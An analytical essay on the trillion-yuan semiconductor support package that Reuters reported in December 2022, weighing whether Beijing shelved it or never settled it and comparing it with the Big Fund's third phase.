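# China's reported trillion-yuan chip support package of 2022 and what became of it

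## What Reuters reported in December 2022

On 13 December 2022 Reuters, citing three unnamed people, reported that China was preparing a support package of more than 1 trillion yuan ($143 billion) for its semiconductor industry, to run over five years. Beijing never announced such a package, and no official document describing one has become public. Within weeks an industry official said he had not heard of the package, and Bloomberg reported that the government was pausing large chip spending. In May 2024 the state registered a new chip investment fund of 344 billion yuan, which may or may not be the same effort in another form.

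Outsiders know about the plan's design only from a single article, *China readying $143 billion package for its chip firms* (Zhu, 2022). Zhu wrote that the plan aimed to make China self-sufficient in chips and to counter American moves to slow China's technological progress.

### Controls, tools and earlier money

The most important of those American moves was two months old. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department issued export rules (the October 2022 controls) that restricted China's access both to advanced chips for AI and supercomputers and to the machines for making advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) sets out where the line ran. Exporters needed a licence to supply any fab, or chip factory, in China that made

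- logic chips (processors) of 16 or 14 nanometres or below, with the three-dimensional transistors usual at that size;
- DRAM, the working memory of computers, at 18 nanometres or less;
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

Smaller nanometre figures mean denser, more advanced chips. If a Chinese company owned the fab, Washington would refuse the licence by default. The rules also barred Americans from helping such fabs without a licence, and covered parts and materials that Chinese firms might use to build their own chipmaking equipment.

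That last provision affected chipmaking equipment, where China was weakest and American, Japanese and Dutch companies dominated the market. According to Zhu, the etching and thermal machines of NAURA Technology Group, a leading Chinese toolmaker, could make only chips of 28 nanometres and above. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, the country's only maker of lithography machines (which print the circuit pattern on the wafer), had reached 90 nanometres, while its Dutch rival ASML was at 3. China also could not catch up one machine at a time. *China’s New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares a single advanced tool to one part of an airliner, because only the complete set produces a finished chip.

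China had already spent heavily on the industry, mostly by other means. Its best-known instrument was the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, a state-backed investor in chip companies. Fortune (2024) puts its first two rounds at 138.7 billion yuan in 2014 and 204.1 billion in 2019. The Star's *China sets up third fund with US$47.5bil to boost semiconductor sector* (2024) makes clear that these sums are registered capital, which is money that shareholders have committed to pay in, possibly over several years. The fund had financed the country's two largest contract chipmakers, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) and Hua Hong, and the memory maker Yangtze Memory Technologies. The two rounds total about 343 billion yuan, so the reported package would have been roughly three times what the Big Fund had raised in eight years.

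The package can also be compared with the US CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022. Zhu summarised the act as $52.7 billion in grants plus a tax credit worth an estimated $24 billion. "Grants" is a little loose, since the White House's *CHIPS and Science Act Will Lower Costs, Create Jobs, Strengthen Supply Chains* (2022) breaks the $52.7 billion into $39 billion of manufacturing incentives, $13.2 billion for research and workforce training, and $500 million for international work on communications security and supply chains. The tax credit returns 25% of what a company invests in chip or chip-equipment manufacturing.

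The two American figures add up to about $77 billion, a little over half of $143 billion. The gap is wider when both packages are measured over five years. *CBO Estimates "Chips-Plus" Bill Would Cost $79 billion*, from the budget watchdog CRFB, reproduces the Congressional Budget Office's projection that only $24.5 billion of the chip fund and $22.1 billion of the credit would come in the five years to 2026, which makes the reported Chinese sum about three times the American one. The Chinese figure is less certain, though, because it is a round total from sources who were not supposed to discuss it, while the American figures come from a published cost estimate for a law.

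### The reported terms

The number of people the article cites varies between parts of the plan, which affects how much confidence each part deserves.

| Element | What Zhu reported | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Size | More than 1 trillion yuan | Three sources |
| Period and form | Five years, mainly subsidies and tax credits | "The sources" |
| Rate of subsidy | 20% of the cost of purchases | Three sources |
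| Start | Possibly as soon as the first quarter of 2023 | Two sources |
| Main use | Most of the money to subsidise purchases of Chinese-made chipmaking equipment, mainly by fabs | "They", directly after the sentence citing two sources |
| Other aims | Building, expanding or modernising plants for fabrication, assembly, packaging and research | "The sources" |
| Likely gainers | State-owned and private firms, notably the toolmakers NAURA, Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC) and Kingsemi | "The sources" |

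The total and the 20% rate are the best-sourced details, and the starting date is less well sourced. It is unclear how many sources said that most of the money would go on equipment, because "they" could mean the two people in the sentence before or all three. That is unfortunate, because this claim does the most to define what kind of plan it was.

The three sources may not have been independent, since all of them could have been relying on the same internal proposal. Zhu named no ministry in charge and no draft document, and did not indicate whether the country's leaders had approved anything. The State Council Information Office, which handles the Chinese government's dealings with the press, did not immediately respond to Reuters. The later version, which ran in The Korea Times as *China readying $143 bil. package for its chip firms*, drops the word "immediately" but still includes no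 confirmation or denial. Zhu also wrote cautiously that China "is working on" the package and that it "could" start in the new year, which is how one would describe a proposal at an advanced stage that might still be dropped.

The numbers also fit together badly if taken literally. Suppose "the majority" means just over half, or about 500 billion yuan. At a rate of 20%, that much subsidy corresponds to 2.5 trillion yuan, or about $358 billion, of purchases of Chinese-made tools. Toolmakers still working at 28 and 90 nanometres would have had to sell that much within five years, roughly equal to China's imports of all chips in 2020, which CSIS puts at more than $350 billion. Perhaps the trillion was a ceiling, or included money already promised elsewhere, or "majority" was one person's impression. The article gives no breakdown. The 20% rate is the most specific of the reported terms and the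 easiest to reason about.

### What a 20% subsidy does

Without support, a fab choosing between an imported and a Chinese etching machine, each priced at 100 million yuan, for example, would probably import, because the foreign machine has a long record in other factories and a faulty one can ruin many wafers. Under the reported package, the fab would get 20 million yuan back if it bought the Chinese machine, reducing its net cost to 80 million. The Chinese machine would then be the better buy as long as any additional stoppages and spoiled wafers cost the fab less than 20 million yuan over the machine's life.

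The refund goes to the fab, but the toolmaker also gains because it sells more machines and can charge more for them. If it charges 125 million yuan, the fab's net cost after the refund is 100 million, the same as for the import. This is why the likely gainers in Zhu's article were toolmakers.

Besides revenue, a toolmaker would gain customers who use its machines in production and report what goes wrong. CSIS argues that companies in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan got much of this feedback by exporting to demanding foreign buyers. Chinese toolmakers had almost no prospect of doing that after October 2022, so they had to get the feedback from domestic fabs.

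The subsidy would have worked best on mature chips. Fabs making these could still import foreign tools, which CSIS judged far better than Chinese ones, but a lower price might have persuaded them to buy Chinese. For chips beyond the October thresholds, fabs could not legally get the foreign machines, and often no Chinese machine could do the job, so there was nothing to subsidise. Had the package gone ahead as reported, its first effect would probably have been more Chinese equipment in factories making older kinds of chips, with any progress towards the advanced chips used in AI coming later and indirectly.

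Reuters called the plan a sign of "a more direct approach". Zhu did not say what it was more direct than, but the Big Fund is an obvious comparison. The Big Fund buys company shares, which it may later sell at a profit or a loss. If it invests 100 million yuan in a fab, the state owns part of the fab, but the managers may well spend the money on Japanese or Dutch machines. The reported package was mostly direct subsidy, which companies would receive without giving up shares or owing repayment. A fab would get the subsidy only if it bought Chinese machines, so the state would be paying directly for the choice of supplier.

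There was a case for trying something other than the Big Fund. Several of its top leaders had been arrested on corruption charges in 2022, and CSIS judges that the government had a poor record of picking winners among chip companies. A flat refund leaves less to fund managers' discretion because each fab decides which domestic tools are worth buying. But companies can claim the refund on inflated prices or on machines they hardly use.

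The plan's tax measures were less of a departure from existing policy. A State Council policy of July 2020, Document No. 8, had already exempted most Chinese chip companies from most import duties and profit taxes, some for as long as ten years. Import duty relief also makes foreign goods cheaper, which works against a subsidy for buying Chinese ones. Zhu reported "preferential tax policies" without details, so it is unclear how much of this would have been new.

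### How investors and AI commentators took it

Investors believed the report, or expected others to. In Hong Kong, SMIC's shares rose by more than 8% after the news and ended the day up nearly 10%, while Hua Hong closed up 17%. Both companies buy equipment, so a refund on tools would have helped them directly. Mainland exchanges had already closed. When they opened on Wednesday, an index of chip companies on Shanghai's STAR market started nearly 4% higher, and SMIC's Shanghai shares rose by as much as 5.2% to a four-month high, according to The Korea Times. These gains are not evidence that the package existed, because traders were reacting to the same article everyone else had read.

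Retellings also began to change the terms. Asia Times reported that the subsidy would cover up to 20% of chipmakers' spending on Chinese tools and raw materials, while Zhu described a flat 20% subsidy on equipment only.

The report bore on an existing argument among people who follow AI policy about whether chip controls hold China back or push it to build an industry that no longer needs foreign suppliers. The argument appears, for example, in the comments under *US restricts GPU sales to China*, an analysis of the controls on LessWrong, a forum with a strong interest in the risks of AI. (GPUs are the processors on which developers train most AI models.) In November 2022 the pseudonymous writer Gwern noted there, with surprise, that no large bailout of the Chinese chip industry seemed to be coming. Chip companies were laying people off, which would be an expensive mistake if managers expected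 government billions within months. According to Bloomberg, officials had also told chipmakers in closed-door meetings that domestic demand would keep them going. Gwern then offered a long explanation of why Xi Jinping might not think advanced chips worth a rescue.

After the Reuters story appeared, Gwern edited the comment to say that the industry's lobbying had finally worked. Another commenter quoted the reported terms and called them "too little, too late". Both treated the package as already decided, but the only new evidence since November was one article about a plan. The layoffs and official silence that had puzzled Gwern that month were still part of the evidence.

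Before the report came out, one person in the thread had expected Chinese chipmakers to do better under lasting sanctions than they had before, because the sanctions would give them a large captive market at home. Another had put the chance of China having a world-leading fab within ten years at under 1%, however much it spent, partly because the United States and its allies could outspend it. A subsidy for Chinese tools is what the first person would expect. But the package would be evidence that the controls spurred investment only if it was real and the controls prompted it.

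Zhu's sources linked the plan to American pressure. CSIS traces the change in Chinese policy to April 2018, when Washington cut off the telecommunications company ZTE from American chips and nearly bankrupted it. Chinese companies began stockpiling chips and tools, and state money shifted towards replacing foreign suppliers, years before the October 2022 controls. A senior US official told CSIS that even before October, "on a scale of one to ten, China was already an eleven". If that is right, Beijing might have drawn up a package like the one reported even without the new controls, and the timing of the report, two months after they were imposed, is weak evidence of their effect.

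## Was the plan shelved, or never settled?

The case that Beijing shelved the reported package rests mainly on a Bloomberg article of 4 January 2023, three weeks after Zhu's. The rival account, that officials never settled on a package, starts from a speech a few days earlier by Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, who had asked around and found nobody who knew of it. Shelving the package would mean that Beijing had adopted it, or come close, and then changed its mind, which did not happen if the package was only ever one side's proposal.

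### Bloomberg's report of a pause

Bloomberg's *Battered by Covid, China Hits Pause on Giant Chip Spending* cites an unstated number of people familiar with the discussions. They said top officials wanted to move away from costly subsidies that had achieved little and encouraged corruption and American sanctions.

Money was the most immediate problem. Many officials doubted that the government could pool a large sum after its spending on Covid. Tax revenue was weak, income from land sales was falling, and the fiscal deficit had reached a record in 2022. *China Economics and Trade Bulletin* (Blaugher, Kaufman and colleagues, 2023), written for a commission that advises the US Congress, reports that official growth in 2022 was 3%, against a target of around 5.5%, and that local governments did not collect enough to cover what they had to spend.

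The same bulletin also contains some evidence that Beijing could have paid for the package. On 14 and 15 December, directly after the Reuters report, the Communist Party's leaders held their annual economic conference and promised more fiscal support for 2023, including "proactive use of deficits" and subsidised interest rates. Such promises are often vague, but the central bank and other state bodies were also reportedly raising more than $100 billion for a fund to rescue failing financial institutions. Spread evenly over five years, the reported package would have cost about 200 billion yuan, or $29 billion, a year. Chip support probably had to compete with banks, property and infrastructure for the available money.

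Officials were also unhappy with the results of earlier spending. The Big Fund had backed scores of companies, yet China still could not compete with the United States on equal terms, and American sanctions had crippled SMIC and Yangtze Memory. In the summer of 2022, China's corruption regulator opened a series of investigations into leading figures in the industry. Many of them worked directly or indirectly with the Big Fund, according to The China Project's *The U.S. deals another blow to China's chip industry*. Bloomberg's sources expected the fund to lose its standing as a result, but that forecast looks wrong given that the fund's third and largest round came in 2024.

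These complaints apply better to the Big Fund than to the package Zhu described, and an official angry about the fund might well have preferred a flat refund. The worry about sanctions is harder to dismiss. If officials believed that visible subsidies had provoked Washington, a trillion-yuan programme was about the most provocative thing they could announce. China had also just opened a dispute over the American controls at the World Trade Organization, whose rules prohibit subsidies that depend on buying domestic goods instead of imports. Officials with these concerns might have dropped the plan or gone ahead quietly, so the lack of an announcement does not show which they did.

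Bloomberg's sources said officials were instead asking Chinese suppliers of semiconductor materials to cut their prices for domestic customers. This costs the treasury nothing, but it is a weak replacement for the reported package. Cheaper materials lower a fab's running costs but give it no reason to try a Chinese etching machine, and the price cuts take revenue from another group of suppliers that China was trying to build up.

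Bloomberg reported, however, that some officials were still pushing for incentives of as much as 1 trillion yuan, while others no longer favored an investment-led approach. It was unclear whether Beijing would give up that approach, according to Bloomberg, and the government could still divert money from elsewhere to its chipmakers. The "pause" in the headline refers to big chip investments in general. Bloomberg did not report that anyone had cancelled the trillion-yuan package, only that officials were still arguing about it. The article is the main source for the claim that the plan was shelved, but it is better evidence that the plan was never settled.

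The pause in investment was also incomplete. In March the South China Morning Post (2023) reported that Yangtze Memory had received $7 billion from state-backed investors, including the Big Fund. The investors may have agreed to this before January, and they bought equity, so the deal is compatible with a refusal to pay new subsidies, but it is harder to reconcile with a general retreat from investing in chip companies.

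### What Wei Shaojun could have known

Wei told an industry conference in Shenzhen that he had asked around about the package Reuters reported and that "no one has spoken about such a plan", according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*. The headline, that the package "is not on the cards", goes further than what he said.

The article dates the speech only to Thursday. Communications Today's *China set to revamp chip strategy after US curbs on advanced tech*, a fuller copy of the article, says that Washington had blacklisted Yangtze Memory "earlier this month". The blacklisting happened in mid-December, so the speech was on either 22 or 29 December 2022. The 29th is more likely, because Blaugher and colleagues cite articles from the same newspaper that have slightly higher serial numbers and came out on 2 and 4 January. Either way, Wei spoke before Bloomberg's report, so he was not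 repeating it.

Wei was well connected. He was a professor at Tsinghua University and president of the association's chip design branch (Ma and Liu, 2023, *Semiconductor industry to overcome challenges*). The association also had ties to the state's investors. JW Insights lists Ding Wenwu as both president of the Big Fund and a director of the association. But Wei's branch represents companies that design chips, and most of those don't buy etching machines because they pay someone else to do the manufacturing. A ministry drawing up a refund on equipment would more likely have consulted finance officials first, then fabs and toolmakers. After a summer of corruption inquiries, officials may also have been reluctant to share unapproved spending plans with the industry.

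Wei also disagreed with the thinking behind such a package. "It's a strategic mistake to only fill in the gaps," he told the conference. He wanted China to build on its strengths, such as mature chips, and he expected a complete redesign of its strategy that would last until at least 2035. Paying fabs to buy Chinese tools fills gaps, although the refund would have worked best in the mature-chip factories that Wei favoured. This doesn't suggest that he misreported what his contacts told him, but he had little reason to keep looking for someone who would confirm the package.

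Wei's statement that he had not heard of the plan is fair evidence against a finished plan but weak evidence against a proposal. Two of Zhu's sources thought the plan could start in the first quarter of 2023. For a refund to begin that soon, ministries would have needed to decide which machines qualified and how fabs would claim, and they could hardly have done this without talking to companies. Someone in Wei's position would probably have heard about it. But he could easily have missed a draft circulating inside one or two ministries. His statement is weaker still as evidence because an official who did know of a secret plan would not have confirmed it in a live-streamed speech.

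Other early sceptics doubted whether the package would work, not whether it existed. Lin, writing in the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES, reported in *China's US$143 billion package for chip industry is not as fearsome* that experts questioned the plan's feasibility and effectiveness. But Lin assumed that China would "soon announce" it, which is firmer than anything Zhu wrote. The full headline compares the package unfavourably with Huawei, the telecoms company. The China Project reports that some observers similarly thought Huawei's own investments in a domestic supply chain could achieve more than a purely governmental effort, partly because Huawei would itself use the chips. Officials in Beijing could have had the same doubts, which would help to explain why some of them resisted the spending.

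### "More than" and "as much as"

Zhu's sources told Reuters that the package was worth "more than" 1 trillion yuan, while Bloomberg's sources said that those still asking for the money wanted "as much as" 1 trillion. (The dollar figures, $143 billion and $145 billion, differ only because of the exchange rate.) In December, The China Project wrote of "nearly" a trillion and expected leaders to consider the matter before the national legislature met on 5 March. This description fits a plan still awaiting a decision.

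Both reports could be accurate if their sources knew about different stages of the plan. Suppose a ministry had drafted a plan costing slightly over 1 trillion yuan. People close to the drafting, or at companies that expected to gain, would describe a package of more than a trillion that could start the next quarter. People who saw the draft reach the officials responsible for the budget would describe a contested request for up to a trillion. In that case, the plan need not have changed between 13 December and 4 January, and Bloomberg would only have found people who knew about the opposition.

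It is also possible that officials changed their minds in those three weeks. Covid infections were surging as China dropped its restrictions, which could have quickly made officials more careful with money. But most of the reasons Bloomberg gave predate the Reuters article. The corruption inquiries began in the summer, revenue had weakened during the year, and the October 2022 controls had already cut off SMIC and Yangtze Memory from major foreign toolmakers. If these problems turned officials against large subsidies, some were probably already opposed when Zhu's sources spoke.

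Bloomberg's article also gives Reuters some support, since its sources described real discussions about a sum of the same size. That support is weaker than a second news organisation's report would normally provide, because by January everyone in the Chinese chip industry could have read the Reuters figure, and Bloomberg's sources may have borrowed it. Later repetitions add no evidence. In February RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, still described a package "on the cards", but it relied on press reports.

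### Whether the sums work

Taken literally, the reported terms imply purchases of 2.5 trillion yuan of Chinese-made machines over five years, or 500 billion yuan (about $72 billion) a year.

SEMI (2023), the chip industry's global trade association, put equipment spending in China in 2022 at $28.3 billion, or about 198 billion yuan, including imports. To use up the subsidy, fabs would have had to buy two and a half times that much equipment every year, all of it Chinese. On the day of the Reuters report, SEMI (2022) forecast that global spending on chipmaking equipment would be $91.2 billion in 2023. The reported terms imply that Chinese toolmakers would win sales worth nearly four-fifths of that.

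China's spending then grew fast. It reached $36.6 billion in 2023 (SEMI, 2024) and a record $49.6 billion in 2024 (SEMI, 2025). In 2025 it was $49.3 billion (SEMI, 2026), or roughly 350 billion yuan, which is still 30% short of 500 billion.

The table below shows what a 20% refund would have cost. The last column assumes that Chinese fabs had stopped importing machines and bought them all from domestic suppliers.

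| Year | China's equipment spending, all suppliers | Cost of a 20% refund if every machine were Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $28.3 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2023 | $36.6 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 2024 | $49.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| 2025 | $49.3 billion | $9.9 billion |

To pay out half of the trillion yuan in five years, the state would have had to spend about $14.3 billion a year. The refund never reaches that amount, even assuming an impossibly high share of Chinese machines. With a more realistic share, say a quarter, the refund at 2025 levels of spending would cost about 17 billion yuan a year, or some 87 billion over five years, which is less than a tenth of the reported total.

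SEMI compiles its figures from its own members and those of the Japanese equipment association, so it may miss some sales by Chinese toolmakers. Even if it missed every such sale in 2025, those sales would have had to total about 1.4 times everything it did count to be consistent with the package's reported terms.

The terms cannot all be literally true unless the total included other things, such as tax relief or support for building plants. Extending the refund to raw materials, as the Asia Times version does, would explain the total only if materials made up most of the spending. The 20% rate could be right in either case.

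This also makes a lack of money a less likely explanation for the refund's disappearance. If spending on machines had stayed at 2022 levels and a quarter of the machines had been Chinese, the refund would have cost about 10 billion yuan a year, a twentieth of the package's average annual cost. Officials who thought a trillion yuan was too much could have kept the refund and dropped nearly everything else.

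A mismatch this large seems more likely in a proposal whose parts nobody had yet reconciled than in a programme that a finance ministry had costed. This only slightly favours the never-settled account, because a reporter compressing a finished plan into a few sentences could produce the same mismatch.

SEMI's figures are less useful for judging whether the pause was real. China's equipment spending rose by 29% in 2023, the year after Bloomberg's report, while spending in the rest of the world fell by about 12%. But a fab can buy machines with profits, loans or local government money, and SEMI counts the sale regardless of who paid. Japan and the Netherlands had also agreed in principle to tighten their export controls, which gave Chinese fabs a reason to buy foreign machines while they could.

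### Evidence that would decide it

The plan was more likely never settled than shelved, mainly because no one has reported that the State Council, China's cabinet, approved it. Without an approval, or something close to one, there was no settled plan to shelve. Evidence that it was shelved could include a dated approval or a notice telling ministries to prepare for claims, particularly if an order to stop followed. Rival drafts with different totals, or a participant's account of a meeting that ended without agreement, would suggest that it was never settled. The lack of an announcement in the first quarter of 2023 doesn't help decide between the two, because it would be expected in either case.

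Another possibility is that Beijing started the refund without announcing it. An analyst could check this in the accounts of listed chipmakers such as SMIC and Hua Hong, which disclose government grants. A general refund at the reported rate should appear there as grants that rise and fall with each company's purchases of Chinese machines, at about one yuan for every five spent. The analyst would need the companies' equipment purchases broken down by the supplier's nationality, and would have to separate any refund from the grants that local governments were already paying.

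## Did the third phase of the Big Fund take its place?

In January 2023, Bloomberg's sources expected the Big Fund to lose its standing. But that September, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had approved a third phase, and on 24 May 2024 the state registered Phase III with capital of 344 billion yuan. Phase III served the same industry as the reported package and came soon after the package dropped out of the news, so it is the natural candidate for a replacement.

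### A better-documented plan

The September report, *Exclusive-China to launch new $40 billion state fund to boost chip industry* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2023), had the same lead reporter as the 2022 article. Two people told Reuters the fund aimed to raise 300 billion yuan ($41 billion). One of them and a third person expected chipmaking equipment to be a main area of investment. Only one person gave a figure for the finance ministry's contribution, 60 billion yuan. Two said the authorities had approved the fund "in recent months", whereas the 2022 article did not mention any approval.

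Official records later confirmed much of this. TechNode gives the stakes of the largest of the 19 shareholders, based on the national company register. *Six banks to invest in big way in IC fund* (Liu and Ma, 2024) gives the sums that the banks promised. The other sums in the table are calculated as percentages of 344 billion yuan.

| Shareholder | Stake | Commitment (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
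| Ministry of Finance | 17.44% | 60 |
| China Development Bank Capital | 10.47% | 36 |
| Shanghai Guosheng Group | 8.72% | 30 |
| Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, China Construction Bank | 6.25% each | 21.5 each |
| Bank of Communications | 5.81% | 20 |
| Postal Savings Bank of China | 2.33% | 8 |
| Ten others | 30.23% together | 104 together |

The ministry's stake is exactly 60 billion yuan, the figure a single anonymous source had given Reuters eight months earlier. This is also mild evidence for the 2022 report, since it suggests that the same reporter could reach people who knew confidential details of chip funding. The evidence is only mild because the sources may have been different people, and an approved fund is easier to describe accurately than a proposal.

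### Who pays, and when

The six banks in the table had never invested in the Big Fund before, according to 鄒's article for the Chinese financial news agency Cailian Press, *商業銀行首度亮相!六大行出資1140億元入股大基金三期*. Together they promised 114 billion yuan, or 33.14% of Phase III's capital. They are paying from their own capital, so a third of the fund never passes through the government's budget. The ministry holds 36.47% of the first fund, according to a filing by SMIC, 中芯国际 (2026), but only about half that share of Phase III.

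This made a large fund much easier to accept for officials facing weak revenue and a record deficit. The state still bears most of the risk, because it controls the banks and collects dividends from them. If the investments do badly, the banks will earn less and have less capital to support lending. But those costs would come years later and would not show up as chip spending.

A change in banking rules helped as well. Regulators make a bank fund part of each asset with its own capital, and the amount depends on the asset's "risk weight". New rules that took effect in January 2024 cut the weight from 400% to 250% for shareholdings that serve state policy and have special approval from the State Council. People in the industry told 鄒 that the Big Fund should qualify. If it does, the banks' 114 billion yuan would tie up 22.8 billion yuan of capital instead of 36.5 billion, at the international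 minimum capital ratio of 8%.

The money may also arrive slowly. Industrial and Commercial Bank of China's *Announcement on External Investment* states that the bank expects to pay its full 21.5 billion yuan within ten years of the fund's registration. Bank of China's *Announcement on External Investment* gives the same terms. Both filings add that the schedule needs official approval under a revised company law due to take effect in July 2024.

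If every shareholder paid in evenly over ten years, Phase III would receive 34.4 billion yuan a year, including 6 billion from the ministry. That is about a sixth of the 200 billion a year that the reported package implied. However, the filings cover only the banks, and other shareholders may pay sooner. If all the money came within five years, Phase III would receive 69 billion yuan a year, about a third of the package's annual amount.

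*China's Big Fund Phase 3* (Li, DIGITIMES, January 2025) reports that the fund launched with an investment of 160 billion yuan, which suggests a faster start. That figure is probably money promised to sub-funds, because no investment in a chip company became public until September. *China strengthens state direction in latest semiconductor-industry push* (The Strategist, Australian Strategic Policy Institute, 2024) gives the fund a 15-year horizon, to 2039.

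The filings also show that a large chip commitment can stay secret for months. Bank of China's board approved its investment on 28 November 2023, and Industrial and Commercial Bank of China's board did so two days later. Both banks withheld the news until 27 May 2024, on the grounds that nobody had yet signed the agreement or set up the fund. Beijing could therefore have taken the reported package quite far without any public document. But the banks had to disclose their investments once the agreement was signed, and nearly four years after the Reuters article, no comparable filing has tied any company to the package.

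### Shares and subsidies

Comparing Phase III's total with that of the reported 2022 package overstates Phase III's support, because the fund gets shares for its money. The subsidy is only the return that the state gives up by accepting worse terms than a private investor would.

Suppose, only to show the scale, that the state accepts a return 3 percentage points a year below the market return for the same risk. On 344 billion yuan, the subsidy would be 0.03 × 344 billion, or about 10 billion yuan a year, if the fund invested all its money at the start. If the money arrived evenly over ten years and was invested as it arrived, the average annual subsidy over the decade would be about half that.

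To provide the reported package's 200 billion yuan a year in support by investing on below-market terms, Phase III would have to earn 58 percentage points less than the market return every year, and it would soon have little left to invest.

Phase III could end up giving companies more than planned if its investments fail. The 2024 Caixin commentary *China’s ‘Big Fund III’ Has Record Capital but Faces Larger Hurdles* identifies a conflict between investors who want returns and chipmakers that struggle to make a profit. But even if Phase III lost everything, it would have given companies 344 billion yuan, about a third of the reported trillion.

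Equity is more useful than a purchase subsidy, though, for a company that has almost nothing to sell yet. Phase III's first publicly disclosed project was an investment of up to 450 million yuan in Piotech Jianke, a subsidiary of the toolmaker Piotech that develops machines for stacking and bonding chips. According to TrendForce's *China’s “Big Fund III” Invested RMB 450 Million in Semiconductor Equipment* (2025), the subsidiary had revenue of only 1.1 million yuan in the first half of 2025 and lost 37 million yuan. A 20% refund on everything its customers bought from it in those six months would have come to about 230,000 yuan.

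Whether the fund's 450 million yuan was partly a gift depends on the price of the shares. The deal valued Piotech Jianke at 2.5 billion yuan before the new investment. If the company raised the full 1.04 billion yuan it sought, the fund's money would buy just under 13%. That is a high price for a company with so little revenue, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it is too high, because the company's value lies in machines still in development.

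A later deal gives a clearer market price. At the end of August 2026, a Phase III vehicle invested 950 million yuan in Primarius, which makes chip-design software, according to 东方财富网's *9.5亿元！大基金三期投资平台重金入局概伦电子* (2026). Competitive bidding set the share price at 38.92 yuan, 38.8% above the minimum. The state evidently didn't get its shares cheaply, and the bidding makes a large hidden subsidy less likely, although a state fund willing to overpay could have pushed up the price.

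### What Phase III has bought

Phase III invests mainly through sub-funds. The most active is Guotou Jixin, which was set up in December 2024 and has capital of 71 billion yuan, 99.9% of it from Phase III. As of January 2026, Phase III had made no direct investments in chip companies, according to TrendForce's *China’s Big Fund Phase III Backs IC Substrate Maker AKM Meadville* (2026). Guotou Jixin had by then backed four companies, including Piotech Jianke and AKM Meadville, which makes the boards that connect chips to the rest of a device. Phase III had also invested in Shanghai Oriental Chip Computing, a developer of high-performance processors, through another vehicle, the National AI Industry Investment Fund.

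In June 2026 Guotou Jixin helped finance the toolmaker AMEC, one of the three companies that Zhu's sources had named as likely to benefit from the reported package. AMEC was buying 64.69% of Hangzhou Sizone, which makes machines that polish wafers flat. Sizone was not yet profitable, according to *54 New Major Asset Restructuring Cases Launched after Release of STAR Market* (He, 2026). AMEC raised 1.5 billion yuan alongside the purchase, and Phase III supplied 53.33% of that, or about 800 million yuan, according to 钛媒体's *中微公司：配募获大基金三期支持，战略收购杭州众硅圆满收官*.

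AMEC's accounts for the Sizone deal, 中微半导体设备's *备考合并财务报表附注* (2026), put the price at 1.576 billion yuan, of which AMEC would pay all but 53 million in its own shares. Most of the new cash was therefore available for purposes other than the acquisition. Under the reported package, customers would have had to buy about 4 billion yuan of AMEC's machines to receive 800 million yuan in refunds.

TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026), citing the Chinese trade outlet ijiwei, describes a shift by August 2026 away from mature fabs and towards advanced packaging (joining several chips into one unit), equipment, materials and AI chips. The fund's AI holdings included YunSilicon, whose chips connect processors in a network, and TsingMicro, which makes chips for running language models on phones and other devices. The first phase, by contrast, had put 60–70% of its capital into chip manufacturing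 and only about 1% into equipment.

Two months later, Phase III invested in a fab through Huaxin Dingxin, the sub-fund that had been leading its work on packaging. The sub-fund took 15% of a Hua Hong company in the eastern city of Wuxi, according to 每日经济新闻's *华虹宏力旗下无锡三期半导体公司增资约41.6亿美元 国家大基金三期旗下基金等入股* (2026). The company's registered capital rose to $4.17 billion, so 15% is about $625 million, or 4.2 billion yuan. Hua Hong plans to make 55,000 wafers a month there using specialty processes, which are usually mature.

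| Company | Business | Phase III's money (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Piotech Jianke | Machines for stacking and bonding chips | Up to 450 |
| Tiansui Xinyuan | Chip designs for vehicle cameras and displays | 300 |
| AMEC | Etching and other chipmaking machines | About 800 |
| Primarius | Chip-design software | 950 |
| Hua Hong's Wuxi company | Fab | About 4,200 |

The fab stake is larger than the other four investments combined. ijiwei's description fits the number of deals better than the money, and one more large fab could make Phase III look much like the first two phases. The five investments total about 6.7 billion yuan, or 2% of the fund's registered capital. The fund has other holdings, so the true share is higher, but the published deals show little sign of rapid spending. If the reported package had started in early 2023 and run at an even pace, it would have paid out roughly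 700 billion yuan by October 2026.

In a much bigger deal in June 2026, SMIC issued new shares worth 40.6 billion yuan to buy out the other owners of a Beijing subsidiary. Cao (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post that this made the "Big Fund" SMIC's third-largest shareholder. The article does not specify which phase of the fund was involved, so the deal could easily be credited to Phase III by mistake.

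SMIC's filing identifies the holder as the original fund, founded in September 2014, whose term runs to September 2029. That fund and a Hong Kong company it owns raised their combined stake in SMIC from 2.92% to 6.80%. The fund received about 65% of the new shares, worth some 26.5 billion yuan, roughly four times the total in the table above. It paid for them with its stake in the unlisted subsidiary, so SMIC received no new state cash. In return, the fund got listed shares that are easier to sell, which a subsidy would not have given it.

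### Replacement or routine third round?

One reason to treat Phase III as the successor is that both plans were meant to make China less dependent on foreign chips, and Reuters' sources named equipment as a priority in both. *Beijing answers Biden’s CHIPS Act with the $47.5 billion Big Fund III* (Gao, 2024) describes the fund as part of a renewed push under American pressure. The timing also fits, because "recent months" in September 2023 probably means the spring or summer, soon after the argument that Bloomberg described.

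Phase III also addressed some of the objections in that argument. It used less budget money, and the Big Fund was considering at least two managers for the new capital. A single company, SINO-IC Capital, had managed the first two rounds, and several of its officials had come under investigation. The Strategist describes closer central oversight, with a former industry ministry official, Zhang Xin, as the fund's president. One could read this as a compromise in which supporters of chip spending got a smaller sum on terms the sceptics could accept.

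But some of those sceptics had wanted to abandon the investment-led approach, and Phase III is the largest example of it yet. The documents do not connect the two plans either. The Industrial and Commercial Bank of China cites "the major decision of the nation" on developing the industry without identifying it, and gives the fund's focus as "the full industrial chain", without singling out equipment. Zhu and colleagues do not mention the reported package, although their lead reporter had broken that story nine months before. If their sources had described the fund as its replacement, they would probably have said so.

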